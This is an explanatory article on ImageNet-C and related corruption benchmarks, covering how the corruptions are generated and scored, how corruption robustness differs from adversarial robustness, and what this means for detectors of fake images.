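# Common image corruption benchmarks and what they show about the robustness of vision models and forensic detectors

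## Background: average-case and worst-case robustness

ImageNet-C tests how well image classifiers cope with ordinary damage to photographs. It was built by Dan Hendrycks of the University of California, Berkeley, and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University. They applied 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to a standard set of test photographs at five strengths each. Researchers run a model on the damaged copies and measure how much more often it makes mistakes than on the originals. Other groups have since copied the method for many vision tasks, including the detection of AI-generated images.

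A *corruption* is a change to an image that the tester chooses without reference to the model under test. An attacker instead searches for the change that one particular model handles worst. A model can do well under corruptions and very badly under attack. This matters a good deal for a model that detects fakes, since somebody usually wants the fake to go undetected.

### Classifiers, ImageNet and clean error

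An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and scores every label on a fixed list. The label with the highest score is its answer. The network learns to do this by training on many photographs with known labels.

ImageNet is the best-known collection of such photographs, and most research uses the part of it created for an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers gathered pictures from Flickr and other search engines and gave each one a single correct label from 1,000 categories. About 1.2 million images are for training, and in practice researchers test models on another 50,000, called the validation set. *Top-1 error* is the share of test images for which the model's highest-scoring label is wrong. Some papers instead report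 top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five highest-scoring labels. This more forgiving measure is reasonable because many photographs show several objects but have only one label. *Clean error* is the top-1 error on undamaged test images.

A model's error rate on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs is a good estimate of its error rate on future images only if those images resemble the validation set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this by building a second test set of 10,000 images from the same source, with the same labelling procedure. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. The best model they tried dropped from 83% to 72%, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. They attributed the drop to slightly harder images, and argued that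 it was not the result of models being fitted to the old test set through years of tuning.

A model can lose a tenth of its accuracy even on a careful copy of the original test. It can lose far more on *out-of-distribution* images, which differ more plainly from the training data. ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to this larger loss because ImageNet includes photos from Flickr, where people tend to upload the sharp, well-lit shot out of several. Robots and security cameras have to work with whatever images they capture.

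### From scattered tests to one benchmark

Several groups had measured the effect of poor image quality before ImageNet-C existed. In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) tested four well-known networks on 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs with blur, noise, reduced contrast and two forms of compression. One network correctly labelled a photograph of a Persian cat, but labelled it "toy poodle" after a little blur and "chow-chow" after added noise. Blur and noise hurt all four networks badly. At a noise level where people still recognised the pictures easily, average accuracy was below 20%. JPEG compression had almost no effect until the quality setting fell below 10 out of 100.

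Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, studied only blur. VGG-16, a standard network of the time, had a top-5 accuracy of 90.9% on sharp photographs and 61.0% under strong defocus blur. Brief fine-tuning on a mixture of sharp and defocused images raised accuracy under defocus blur to 87.0%. It also slightly lowered accuracy under horizontal motion blur, from 83.3% to 80.7%, so training on one type of blur does not necessarily help with another.

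*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) found that people were more robust than networks to noise and low contrast. The enlarged study, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), used twelve kinds of degradation and nearly 83,000 human trials. Networks trained on a given distortion beat people on that distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, fell to chance level on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, even though the two look much alike to people. Researchers were still analysing the study's data in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026).

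These results were hard to compare because one group reported top-5 accuracy under blur, another reported accuracy over 16 broad categories, and each chose its own distortions and strengths. Researchers could also pick distortions that favored their new methods. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a fixed test to prevent what they called "moving goal posts and result cherry picking". Their July 2018 draft, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, already contained all 15 corruptions, along with a collection of icons for testing unfamiliar drawing styles. The final paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2019, replaced the icons with ImageNet-P, a companion test of whether a model's answer stays steady while an image changes very slightly from frame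 to frame.

### Two definitions

The 2019 paper also has formal definitions of the two kinds of robustness. *Corruption robustness* is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image and $y$ its correct label, and $(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}$ means that the pair comes at random from $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution that also supplied the training data. The function $c$ is a corruption: it takes an image and returns a damaged copy. The classifier $f$ then labels the copy, and $\mathbb{P}$ is the probability that the label is right. Finally $\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}$ averages that probability over the set of corruptions $C$, ideally giving each one a weight that matches how often it occurs in the world. (A bracket is out of place in the printed formula, but the meaning is clear.)

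Nobody has good figures for how often fog or frosted glass gets in front of a camera, so the benchmark gives its 15 corruption types equal weight. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard, scores models by their average accuracy over types and severities, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of an older network, AlexNet.

For *adversarial robustness* Hendrycks and Dietterich print a formula that they describe as a popular one:

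$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

The attacker adds $\delta$ to the image, where $\delta$ is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. Its size is $\|\delta\|_p$, where $p$ determines how size is measured. This is the largest change to any single value when $p=\infty$, and the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, when $p=2$. The bound $b$ on this size is called the *perturbation budget*. It must be small enough that the correct label stays the same, since otherwise a changed prediction could be correct. For ImageNet, Croce and colleagues set it at 4/255 with $p=\infty$, which means no colour value can change by more than 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. The minimum corresponds to the $\delta$ within this budget that does the most harm.

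Read literally, this formula is not the standard definition. The minimum stands outside the probability, so the attacker must settle on one $\delta$ first and then add that same $\delta$ to every image. The usual definition lets the attacker start afresh with each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le b}\mathbf{1}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. An image counts as a success only if the classifier labels it correctly under every change within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it this way round, with the worst case inside the average (in terms of the model's loss, so that their minimum becomes a maximum), and RobustBench follows the same order.

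Suppose a test set contains two photographs. One change within the budget fools the classifier only on the first, another fools it only on the second, and no change fools it on both. The literal formula gives 50%, because any single change leaves at least one photograph correctly classified, while the standard definition gives 0%, because it allows a different change for each photograph. The literal figure is never lower than the standard one, so it can overstate the model's robustness. The formula is most likely a slip of notation, since elsewhere in the paper Hendrycks and Dietterich describe an adversarial image as a clean image with a distortion crafted to confuse the classifier, which matches the per-image definition.

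Researchers have also studied the worst case for a single perturbation applied to every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found single patterns that change a network's prediction on most photographs. With no colour value moving by more than 10 steps out of 255, one pattern changed VGG-F's prediction on 93.7% of validation images, and another changed the deeper ResNet-152's prediction on 84.0%. That limit is two and a half times RobustBench's, but the rates are still startlingly high for a pattern made without seeing the image under attack.

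### One photograph, damaged twice

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, give an example with VGG-F and a photograph of a cauliflower, which the network labels correctly. They add random noise, much like the grain from a camera sensor in poor light, and increase it until the label changes to "artichoke". They then compute, from the network itself, the smallest change to the clean photograph that alters the label, which again becomes "artichoke". The random noise has to be roughly 400 times as large as the computed change, and it is plainly visible.

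If the noise were only as large as the computed change, VGG-F would almost certainly still classify the photograph as "cauliflower", and a test that averaged over such noise would record a success. Under the standard definition of adversarial robustness, with a perturbation limit of the same size, the photograph is a failure. The gap is so large because of the geometry of a space with as many dimensions as an image has pixel values.

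How does one compute a harmful change? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a quick way, the fast gradient sign method. Training a network already requires a loss, a number that is high when the answer is bad, and a way to calculate how the loss responds to small adjustments. The attacker does this calculation for the pixels. For each colour value it yields a direction, up or down, that makes the loss grow, and the attacker moves every value by the same tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in its own bad direction:

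$$x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

with $L$ the loss, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $\nabla_x$ the gradient with respect to the image. In their demonstration $\varepsilon$ was about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store, and it was enough to turn one network's answer from panda to gibbon, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) records.

The two kinds of robustness also need different measurements. One can estimate an average by taking the mean over a few thousand random cases. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that this cannot work for a worst case, because a system that fails once in a billion random trials has a more than 99.9% chance of passing a million of them without a failure. Evaluators have to search for the failure instead, and a better search might find one that an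 earlier search missed. Accuracy under any particular attack is therefore only an upper limit on adversarial robustness.

What an attacker can find depends on how much they know about the target model. A *white-box* attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters, and can therefore calculate gradients directly. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker prepares the image on other models and then tries it on the target. This often succeeds because different networks tend to make the same mistakes. For example, a universal pattern that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed on VGG-19 changed more than half of the answers of each of five other networks. Transfer attacks are still weaker than white-box attacks. One network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks, on small images in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against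 transfer attacks. A success rate therefore means little unless the attacker's access, budget and aim are known. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, makes the same point about attacks on robots.

### Forensic detectors

A *forensic detector* is a model that classifies images as real or fake, where "fake" means generated or manipulated. It typically gives each image a score, higher for more suspicious ones, and the user sets a threshold above which an image counts as fake.

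A detector's accuracy depends on where the user sets the threshold for calling an image fake, so researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of fakes that the detector catches against the share of real images that it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random fake scores higher than a random real image, so guessing at random gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. For example, three fakes and three real images form nine pairs, and if the fake scores higher in eight of them, the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it would not change if recompression lowered every score by the same amount, but some fakes would then fall below a threshold that the user had chosen on clean images.

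Images rarely reach a detector straight from the camera or generator. People crop and screenshot them, and websites resize and recompress them. This *post-processing* is corruption in the ImageNet-C sense because it is done without the detector in mind, so averaging over typical cases is a sensible way to measure its effect.

Someone who makes a fake to deceive people has the detector in mind. Carlini and colleagues list filters for pornography, spam and malware among the systems that people have a motive to evade, and the same is true of forensic detectors. In each case, the attacker benefits from only one kind of error. A spammer wants spam to pass as legitimate mail and gains nothing when legitimate mail is marked as spam. Similarly, a forger needs only for a fake to pass as real.

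Attackers can sometimes evade a model without using its gradients. In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) added random impulse noise to photographs, at an average density of about 14%. Google's commercial image-recognition service then returned completely different labels, though people could still see what the pictures showed. They noted that someone could use the same noise to get an inappropriate image past a filter. Impulse noise is one of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, so corruption scores are relevant to this kind of attack, but only when the attacker chooses the noise without using the model.

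## How the corrupted images are made

Hendrycks and Dietterich produced ImageNet-C by running a short program on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The program first scales the photograph's shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224 square, which is the usual preparation for ImageNet models. It then applies one corruption at one severity and saves the result as a lightly compressed JPEG file. With 15 corruption types at five severities each, every photograph yields 75 corrupted copies, for a total of 3.75 million files.

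Most types of corruption are partly random. For example, Hendrycks and Dietterich gave every photograph its own fog cloud, because real fog varies even when it is equally thick. But they generated the images only once, and everyone who downloads the files tests on the same ones. This means one group can't score worse than another just because its fog happened to be thicker.

### Fifteen types in four groups

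The table lists the physical cause each corruption type imitates and the type's main setting at severities 1 to 5. The settings come from yamle, a machine-learning toolkit whose developers adapted the benchmark's code to other image sizes and rewrote its motion blur. Colour values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness).

| Group | Corruption | What it imitates | Main setting, severity 1 to 5 |
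|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | sensor noise in low light | standard deviation 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 |
| | Shot noise | light arriving as separate particles | particles per unit of brightness 60, 25, 12, 5, 3 |
| | Impulse noise | bit errors | share of colour values set to 0 or 1: 3%, 6%, 9%, 17%, 27% |
| Blur | Defocus blur | a lens out of focus | disc radius 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 pixels |
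| | Frosted glass blur | a view through frosted glass | pixels trade places over at most 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 pixels |
| | Motion blur | a fast-moving camera | width of the smear 3, 5, 8, 12, 15 |
| | Zoom blur | a camera rushing towards the object | largest enlargement about 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% |
| Weather | Snow | falling snow | several settings at once |
| | Frost | ice crystals on a lens or window | weight of the ice picture 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.75 |
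| | Fog | fog | amount 1.5, 2, 2.5, 2.5, 3 |
| | Brightness | stronger daylight | added brightness 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 |
| Digital | Contrast | flat lighting | contrast that remains 40%, 30%, 20%, 10%, 5% |
| | Elastic transformation | stretching of small regions | several settings at once |
| | Pixelation | enlarging a low-resolution image | side length before enlarging 60%, 50%, 40%, 30%, 25% |
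| | JPEG compression | heavy file compression | quality 25, 18, 15, 10, 7 |

The program makes snow by generating random noise, enlarging it, deleting the weaker specks and smearing the rest along a slanting line. It then whitens the photograph a little and adds the streaks twice, the second time upside down. It makes frost by blending in part of a real photograph of ice. The code in yamle lists six such photographs but draws only from the first five, apparently because of a numbering error.

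### Four corruptions step by step

Gaussian noise is the simplest:

$$x'=\mathrm{clip}\,(x+\sigma n),\qquad n\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

Here $x$ is one colour value of one pixel, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation in the table, and $n$ is a random number that the program draws anew for every colour value. The clip function turns results below 0 into 0 and results above 1 into 1. On a scale from 0 to 255, a typical change before clipping is 20 steps at severity 1 and 97 steps at severity 5.

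These changes are much larger than is typical in research on attacks. *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (2023) reports an average Euclidean length of 99.3 for ImageNet-C's severity-5 Gaussian noise. Changing every colour value of a 224-by-224 image by 4 steps, the most that RobustBench allows an attacker, gives a length of 6.1.

Defocus blur replaces each pixel with an average over a disc around it:

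$$x'(i,j)=\sum_{u,v}K(u,v)\,x(i+u,\,j+v)$$

The weights $K$ are equal inside a disc of the given radius and zero outside it, apart from some softening at the edge. They add up to 1. An out-of-focus lens does much the same by spreading each point of light into a small disc. The average covers 29 pixels at a radius of 3 and 317 at a radius of 10. The program uses one radius for the whole picture, whereas a real camera focused on a dog in the foreground would blur only the trees behind it.

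Fog needs a random cloud. The program makes one with the diamond-square algorithm, which comes from computer graphics. It works on a square grid whose side is a power of two, 256 by default, and begins with a single value at the corners:

1. The centre of each square receives the average of the square's four corners, plus a random offset.
2. The midpoint of each side receives the average of its four nearest neighbours in the grid so far, plus another random offset.
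3. The squares are now half as wide. The program shrinks the range of the offsets and starts again from step 1, until every point has a value.

The large early offsets produce broad banks of fog and the small later ones produce wisps. The program rescales the finished cloud to run from 0 to 1, which gives a fog map $F$, and mixes it with the photograph:

$$x'=(x+aF)\,\frac{m}{m+a}$$

where $a$ is the amount of fog in the table and $m$ is the largest colour value in the photograph. A second setting controls how quickly the offsets shrink. At severity 1 their range falls to a quarter with each round, and at severity 5 only to about half, so stronger fog is also patchier.

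For a photograph that contains some pure white, $m=1$, and severity 5 is $x'=(x+3F)/4$. Fine detail keeps a quarter of its contrast regardless of how thick the fog is at that point. Where the fog map is close to 0, the photograph's brightness drops to almost a quarter, which real fog would not do.

For JPEG compression the program has nothing to simulate. It saves the photograph as an actual JPEG at low quality and opens it again. JPEG software divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from smooth to fine. It then rounds the strength $s_k$ of each pattern to a multiple of a step size $q_k$:

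$$\hat{s}_k=q_k\cdot\mathrm{round}(s_k/q_k)$$

JPEG compression rounds weak patterns to zero, which saves space but leaves visible block edges and halos. In the most common JPEG software, quality 50 uses a standard table of rounding step sizes. Quality 25 doubles them, and quality 7 makes them about seven times as large.

Dodge and Karam found that JPEG compression had almost no effect until the quality fell below 10, which would make most of this scale harmless. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, got a different result with another network, Inception v3. It labelled 75.9% of clean photographs correctly and averaged 56.2% over the five JPEG settings. If quality 7 had reduced accuracy to zero and the other four settings had done no harm, the average would still have been 61%. So the network must also have lost accuracy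 at quality 10 or above.

### What saving the files does to them

Saving an ImageNet-C image compresses it again as a JPEG. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that an image with Gaussian noise therefore also has slight JPEG damage. Ali Borji's GitHub repository *ObjectNet Reanalysis and Annotations* (2020) contains what looks like their script for a 64-pixel edition, and the script saves images at quality 85. The rounding steps at that quality are only about 30% as large as the standard ones, and people can hardly see the effect.

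Saving corrupted images to files can greatly affect a network's accuracy on them. Ford and colleagues compared the stored files with corruptions computed in memory and never saved. They tested Inception v3 after ordinary training and after training on images with Gaussian noise of varying strength. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption | Ordinary training, in memory | Ordinary training, stored files | Noise training, in memory | Noise training, stored files |
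|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 36.6 | 67.5 | 40.3 |
| Shot noise | 38.7 | 34.3 | 67.5 | 38.8 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0 | 34.7 | 66.4 | 37.7 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3 | 31.1 | 43.4 | 32.9 |
| Frosted glass blur | 26.4 | 19.3 | 39.4 | 29.8 |
| Zoom blur | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.0 | 33.1 |

Training on noise raised accuracy under Gaussian noise by 27 points when the test images were corrupted in memory, but by less than 4 points when they were read from the compressed files. At severity 5, the noise-trained network classified 57% of the in-memory images correctly, compared with 10% of the stored ones. It identified one noisy picture as a space shuttle with 99% confidence, but as a submarine after the picture was compressed.

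A likely reason is that the network had learned to ignore noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. JPEG compression rounds away some of the fine patterns in the noise and usually stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness, which blends the noise of neighbouring pixels. The remaining noise looks the same to a person but has different statistics.

Ford and colleagues attribute the whole difference to compression, but it may not be the only cause. Even at the mildest contrast setting, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 68.2% on images corrupted in memory to 62.5% on the stored files. That is a large drop for compression at quality 85 to cause on images without added noise. Inception v3 normally takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, and the stored images are smaller, which could account for part of the gap.

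A score on "ImageNet-C" is hard to interpret without knowing which version the researchers used. The project's instructions, which ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness* reproduces, strongly favour the stored files so that everybody gets the same result. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) avoids the problem by treating the stored and in-memory versions of most corruption types as separate tests. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, also includes a regenerated edition. Its developers later corrected the order of cropping and resizing and the file encoding, so two releases of that edition contain different images.

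### Severity, realism and image size

For several corruption types, distortion does not increase evenly with the severity level. At severity 1, the contrast corruption already removes 60% of the contrast, while the brightness corruption raises brightness by only a tenth of the full range. Elastic transformation produces a different kind of distortion at severity 3 than at severity 2. At severity 2, the program skews the picture by moving three reference points by up to 20% of its width. At severity 3, it moves them by only up to 2% but adds fine ripples. Severity 3 could therefore be easier than severity 2 for some networks.

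Five fixed severity settings also leave gaps in the range of corruption tested. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) measures how much each image visibly changes. None of ImageNet-C's defocused images scored below 0.2 or above 0.8, so the benchmark tests neither very slight nor extreme defocus blur. The other eight corruption types in the comparison also had gaps.

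Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their severity range as running from "negligible to pulverizing". *SwordBench* (2026), which tests methods for steering a model's internal representation of an image, leaves out severity 5, the highest level, because the damage often hides the object. A wrong answer is weak evidence of a fault in the model if nobody can tell what the picture shows. *SwordBench* also found that CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions, visibly lost accuracy from severity 3 under Gaussian noise and from severity 4 under shot noise.

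Larger changes to an image don't always make it harder for models to classify. *Benchmark Generation Framework* produced its own noisy version of ImageNet, with an average noise length of 58.8, compared with 99.3 in ImageNet-C. For blur, the figures were 25.6 and 79.8. Ten of the models that ranked highest on ImageNet-C still lost more accuracy on the new images than on ImageNet-C.

ImageNet-C applies its corruptions one at a time, apart from the compression at the end. This makes it easy to see which kind of damage a model handles badly, but a photograph taken on a foggy evening is likely to be dim, noisy and compressed as well. The benchmark would not reveal that a model could handle each of these separately but fail on the combination. Tests of forensic detectors often chain several operations for this reason.

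The weather effects are the least realistic. The program uses no information about the scene, so it lays fog as thickly over a nearby face as over a distant hill, and it can add snow to a kitchen. The images still test whether a model works when an unfamiliar haze or pattern covers the picture, but they are weaker evidence of how a camera on a car would perform in a real snowstorm.

Finally, the settings suit only one image size. Halving the width and height of a noisy image makes each new pixel an average of four old ones, which halves the strength of independent noise. For this reason, *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023), a study of networks modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex, used Tiny ImageNet-C for its 64-pixel models instead of shrinking ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich made Tiny ImageNet-C at that size. Enlarging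 an image strengthens its blur, since a blur disc of 10 pixels grows with the picture.

### The training rule and the validation corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich want the benchmark to measure how a model handles corruptions it has not seen before. They therefore ask researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions, and to say so clearly if they do. Researchers may still train with other distortions, including uniform noise, and use standard practices such as random cropping and mirroring.

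*MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) shows how much training on the test corruptions can inflate a model's measured robustness. Mu and Gilmer used MNIST, a collection of small black-and-white images of handwritten digits, and started with 31 corruptions and a simple network trained only on clean digits. Further training on all 31 corruptions raised the network's average accuracy on corrupted images to 98.0%. When they instead left out one corruption at a time and tested on it, the average rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%.

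The average gain is small, but accuracy on individual corruptions changed a lot in both directions. Training on the other 30 corruptions raised accuracy on shifted digits from 56% to 87%, but it lowered accuracy on digits with an inverted stripe down the middle from 91% to 75%. Training on many corruptions can therefore help with an unfamiliar one, but it is hard to predict which ones it will help with.

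Researchers still need some corrupted images for choosing between versions of a model. If they used the test images for this, they would gradually fit their choices to the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra types for the purpose, one per group:

- *Speckle noise* is stronger where the image is brighter. The program computes $x'=\mathrm{clip}(x+x\sigma n)$, with $\sigma$ from 0.15 to 0.6.
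- *Gaussian blur* averages each pixel with its neighbours and gives distant ones less weight. The width of the blur runs from 1 to 6 pixels.
- *Spatter* imitates drops on the lens, which are water at severities 1 to 3 and mud at 4 and 5.
- *Saturate* changes how colourful the image is. The first two severities wash the colours out and the other three exaggerate them.

Two of these closely resemble test types. Speckle noise is similar to shot noise, which also grows stronger with brightness, and Gaussian blur is similar to defocus blur. Tuning a model on the validation types therefore exposes it indirectly to part of the test.

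*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) combines the two sets and reports the average accuracy over all 19 corruption types. This is a reasonable summary, but it isn't comparable with an average over 15. The description of a widely used corruption package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, suggests that anyone who insists on training with the 15 should reverse the sets' roles and test on the other four.

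### Benchmarks built on the same method

CIFAR-10-C, also made by Hendrycks and Dietterich, applies the corruptions to CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. It is much quicker to run than ImageNet-C. The images come as plain arrays of numbers, according to the dataset's download page, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), and Ford and colleagues note that saving them this way did not degrade them further.

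CIFAR-10-C uses far gentler settings than ImageNet-C because a tiny image has less detail to lose. In yamle's code, its strongest Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, between severities 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C. Its strongest JPEG setting is quality 40, milder than any JPEG setting in ImageNet-C. According to an older copy of the project's instructions on GitHub, progress on CIFAR-10-C may be much less informative about progress on ImageNet-C. Tiny ImageNet-C is between the two in image size. Its frost images had a fault, which *Tiny ImageNet-C (Fixed)* (2023) corrects.

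MNIST-C uses 15 corruptions, seven of them adapted from ImageNet-C. The others include rotating or shifting the digit, drawing zigzag lines across it and showing only its edges. Mu and Gilmer chose the 15 from 31 candidates, looking for types that fool networks in different ways while leaving the digit readable to people. Each has a single severity, which they tuned until networks made mistakes. Their simple network made roughly ten times as many errors on the corrupted digits as on clean ones.

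They also tested three networks trained to resist attacks, and all three made more than twice as many errors as the simple one. On brightened images, one of them fell to 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten digits, while the simple network stayed at 97%. An earlier analysis of one attack-resistant MNIST network may explain this. That network had learned to treat every pixel as either black or white, with a cut-off halfway. This removes small changes very effectively, but brightening the whole image can push the dark background over the cut-off.

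In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) applied the 15 corruptions to object detection, in which a model must find each object in a scene and draw a box around it. They corrupted three existing image datasets, including one of street scenes, and adapted the code to work on images of any size. On the corrupted images, standard models kept only 30 to 60% of their original performance.

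Kamann and Rother (2020), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, did the same for models that label every pixel, for instance as road, pavement or pedestrian. They added corruptions that more closely match those from real cameras, including blur from lens aberrations and noise whose strength depends on brightness.

Both versions still paint the weather on flat. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* by using the distance from the camera to each point in the scene. In the standard optical model of fog, a point at distance $z$ appears as

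$$x'=x\,e^{-\beta z}+A\,(1-e^{-\beta z})$$

where $A$ is the colour of the fog and $\beta$ its density. Nearby objects stay clear and distant ones fade into $A$. With distances available, the same approach can blur only what lies outside the plane of focus, and can make nearby objects smear more than distant ones when the camera moves sideways. ImageNet photographs come without distances, so Kar and colleagues had a neural network estimate them from the picture. Where it misjudges the scene, the fog will be wrong as well.

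## How a model is scored

A classifier run on all of ImageNet-C has 75 error rates, one for each corruption at each severity, plus an error rate on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich condense these into two scores. The mean Corruption Error (mCE) measures how often the model is wrong on corrupted images, and the relative mCE measures how much worse it does on them than on clean images. Both scores use AlexNet, a network from 2012, as the baseline.

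### Corruption Error, mCE and relative mCE

Write $E^f_{s,c}$ for the top-1 error of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The Corruption Error adds up the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet:

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for the difficulty of each corruption. Averaged over the severities, AlexNet mislabels 92.3% of photographs with impulse noise and 56.5% of brightened ones, so a model with a 50% error rate would improve on AlexNet greatly for impulse noise but only slightly for brightness. The mCE is the average of the 15 Corruption Errors, which researchers usually write as percentages. AlexNet's mCE is 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

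A model can have a low mCE simply because it makes few mistakes on any kind of image. To isolate the damage done by the corruption, the relative version first subtracts each network's clean error:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}$$

The relative mCE measures how much a classifier's error rises from clean to corrupted images, divided by the same rise for AlexNet and averaged over the 15 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich had in mind a case where one classifier has a mediocre clean error that hardly rises under corruption, while another has an excellent clean error that rises sharply. The second can still have the lower mCE.

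ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that many robustness papers use as their standard model, shows how the two scores work. Its clean error is 23.9%, against 43.5% for AlexNet. Under Gaussian noise AlexNet's average error is 88.6% and ResNet-50's Corruption Error is 80, so ResNet-50's own error is about $0.80\times 88.6=70.9\%$. The relative figure is

$$\frac{70.9-23.9}{88.6-43.5}=\frac{47.0}{45.1}\approx 1.04,$$

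or 104. ResNet-50 makes a fifth fewer mistakes than AlexNet on noisy images, but the noise costs it slightly more: 47 percentage points against 45. Its advantage on noisy images comes from its head start on clean ones.

For brightness, AlexNet's error is 56.5% and the Corruption Error is 57, which gives ResNet-50 an error of about 32.2%:

$$\frac{32.2-23.9}{56.5-43.5}=\frac{8.3}{13.0}\approx 0.64$$

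Here ResNet-50 loses 8 points and AlexNet loses 13, so ResNet-50 is more robust by both measures. The published relative figure is 62, and the difference comes from rounding. The denominator is so small that a Corruption Error printed as 57 is compatible with a relative figure anywhere from 62 to 66.

### From AlexNet to ResNet-50

Hendrycks and Dietterich scored seven networks that had trained only on clean ImageNet photographs.

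| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |

Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, the mCE fell by almost a quarter while the relative mCE rose, because the newer network improved nearly as much on corrupted images as on clean ones. AlexNet's 15 published errors average 78.9%. Multiplying each by ResNet-50's Corruption Error gives ResNet-50's own errors, which average about 61.0%. ResNet-50's error is therefore roughly 18 points lower than AlexNet's on corrupted images and almost 20 points lower on clean ones. Corruption raises ResNet-50's error by 37 points, compared with 35 for AlexNet.

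Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy explained most of the apparent progress, and that from AlexNet to ResNet "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed". But some other architectures they tried, such as DenseNets, brought the relative mCE below 100.

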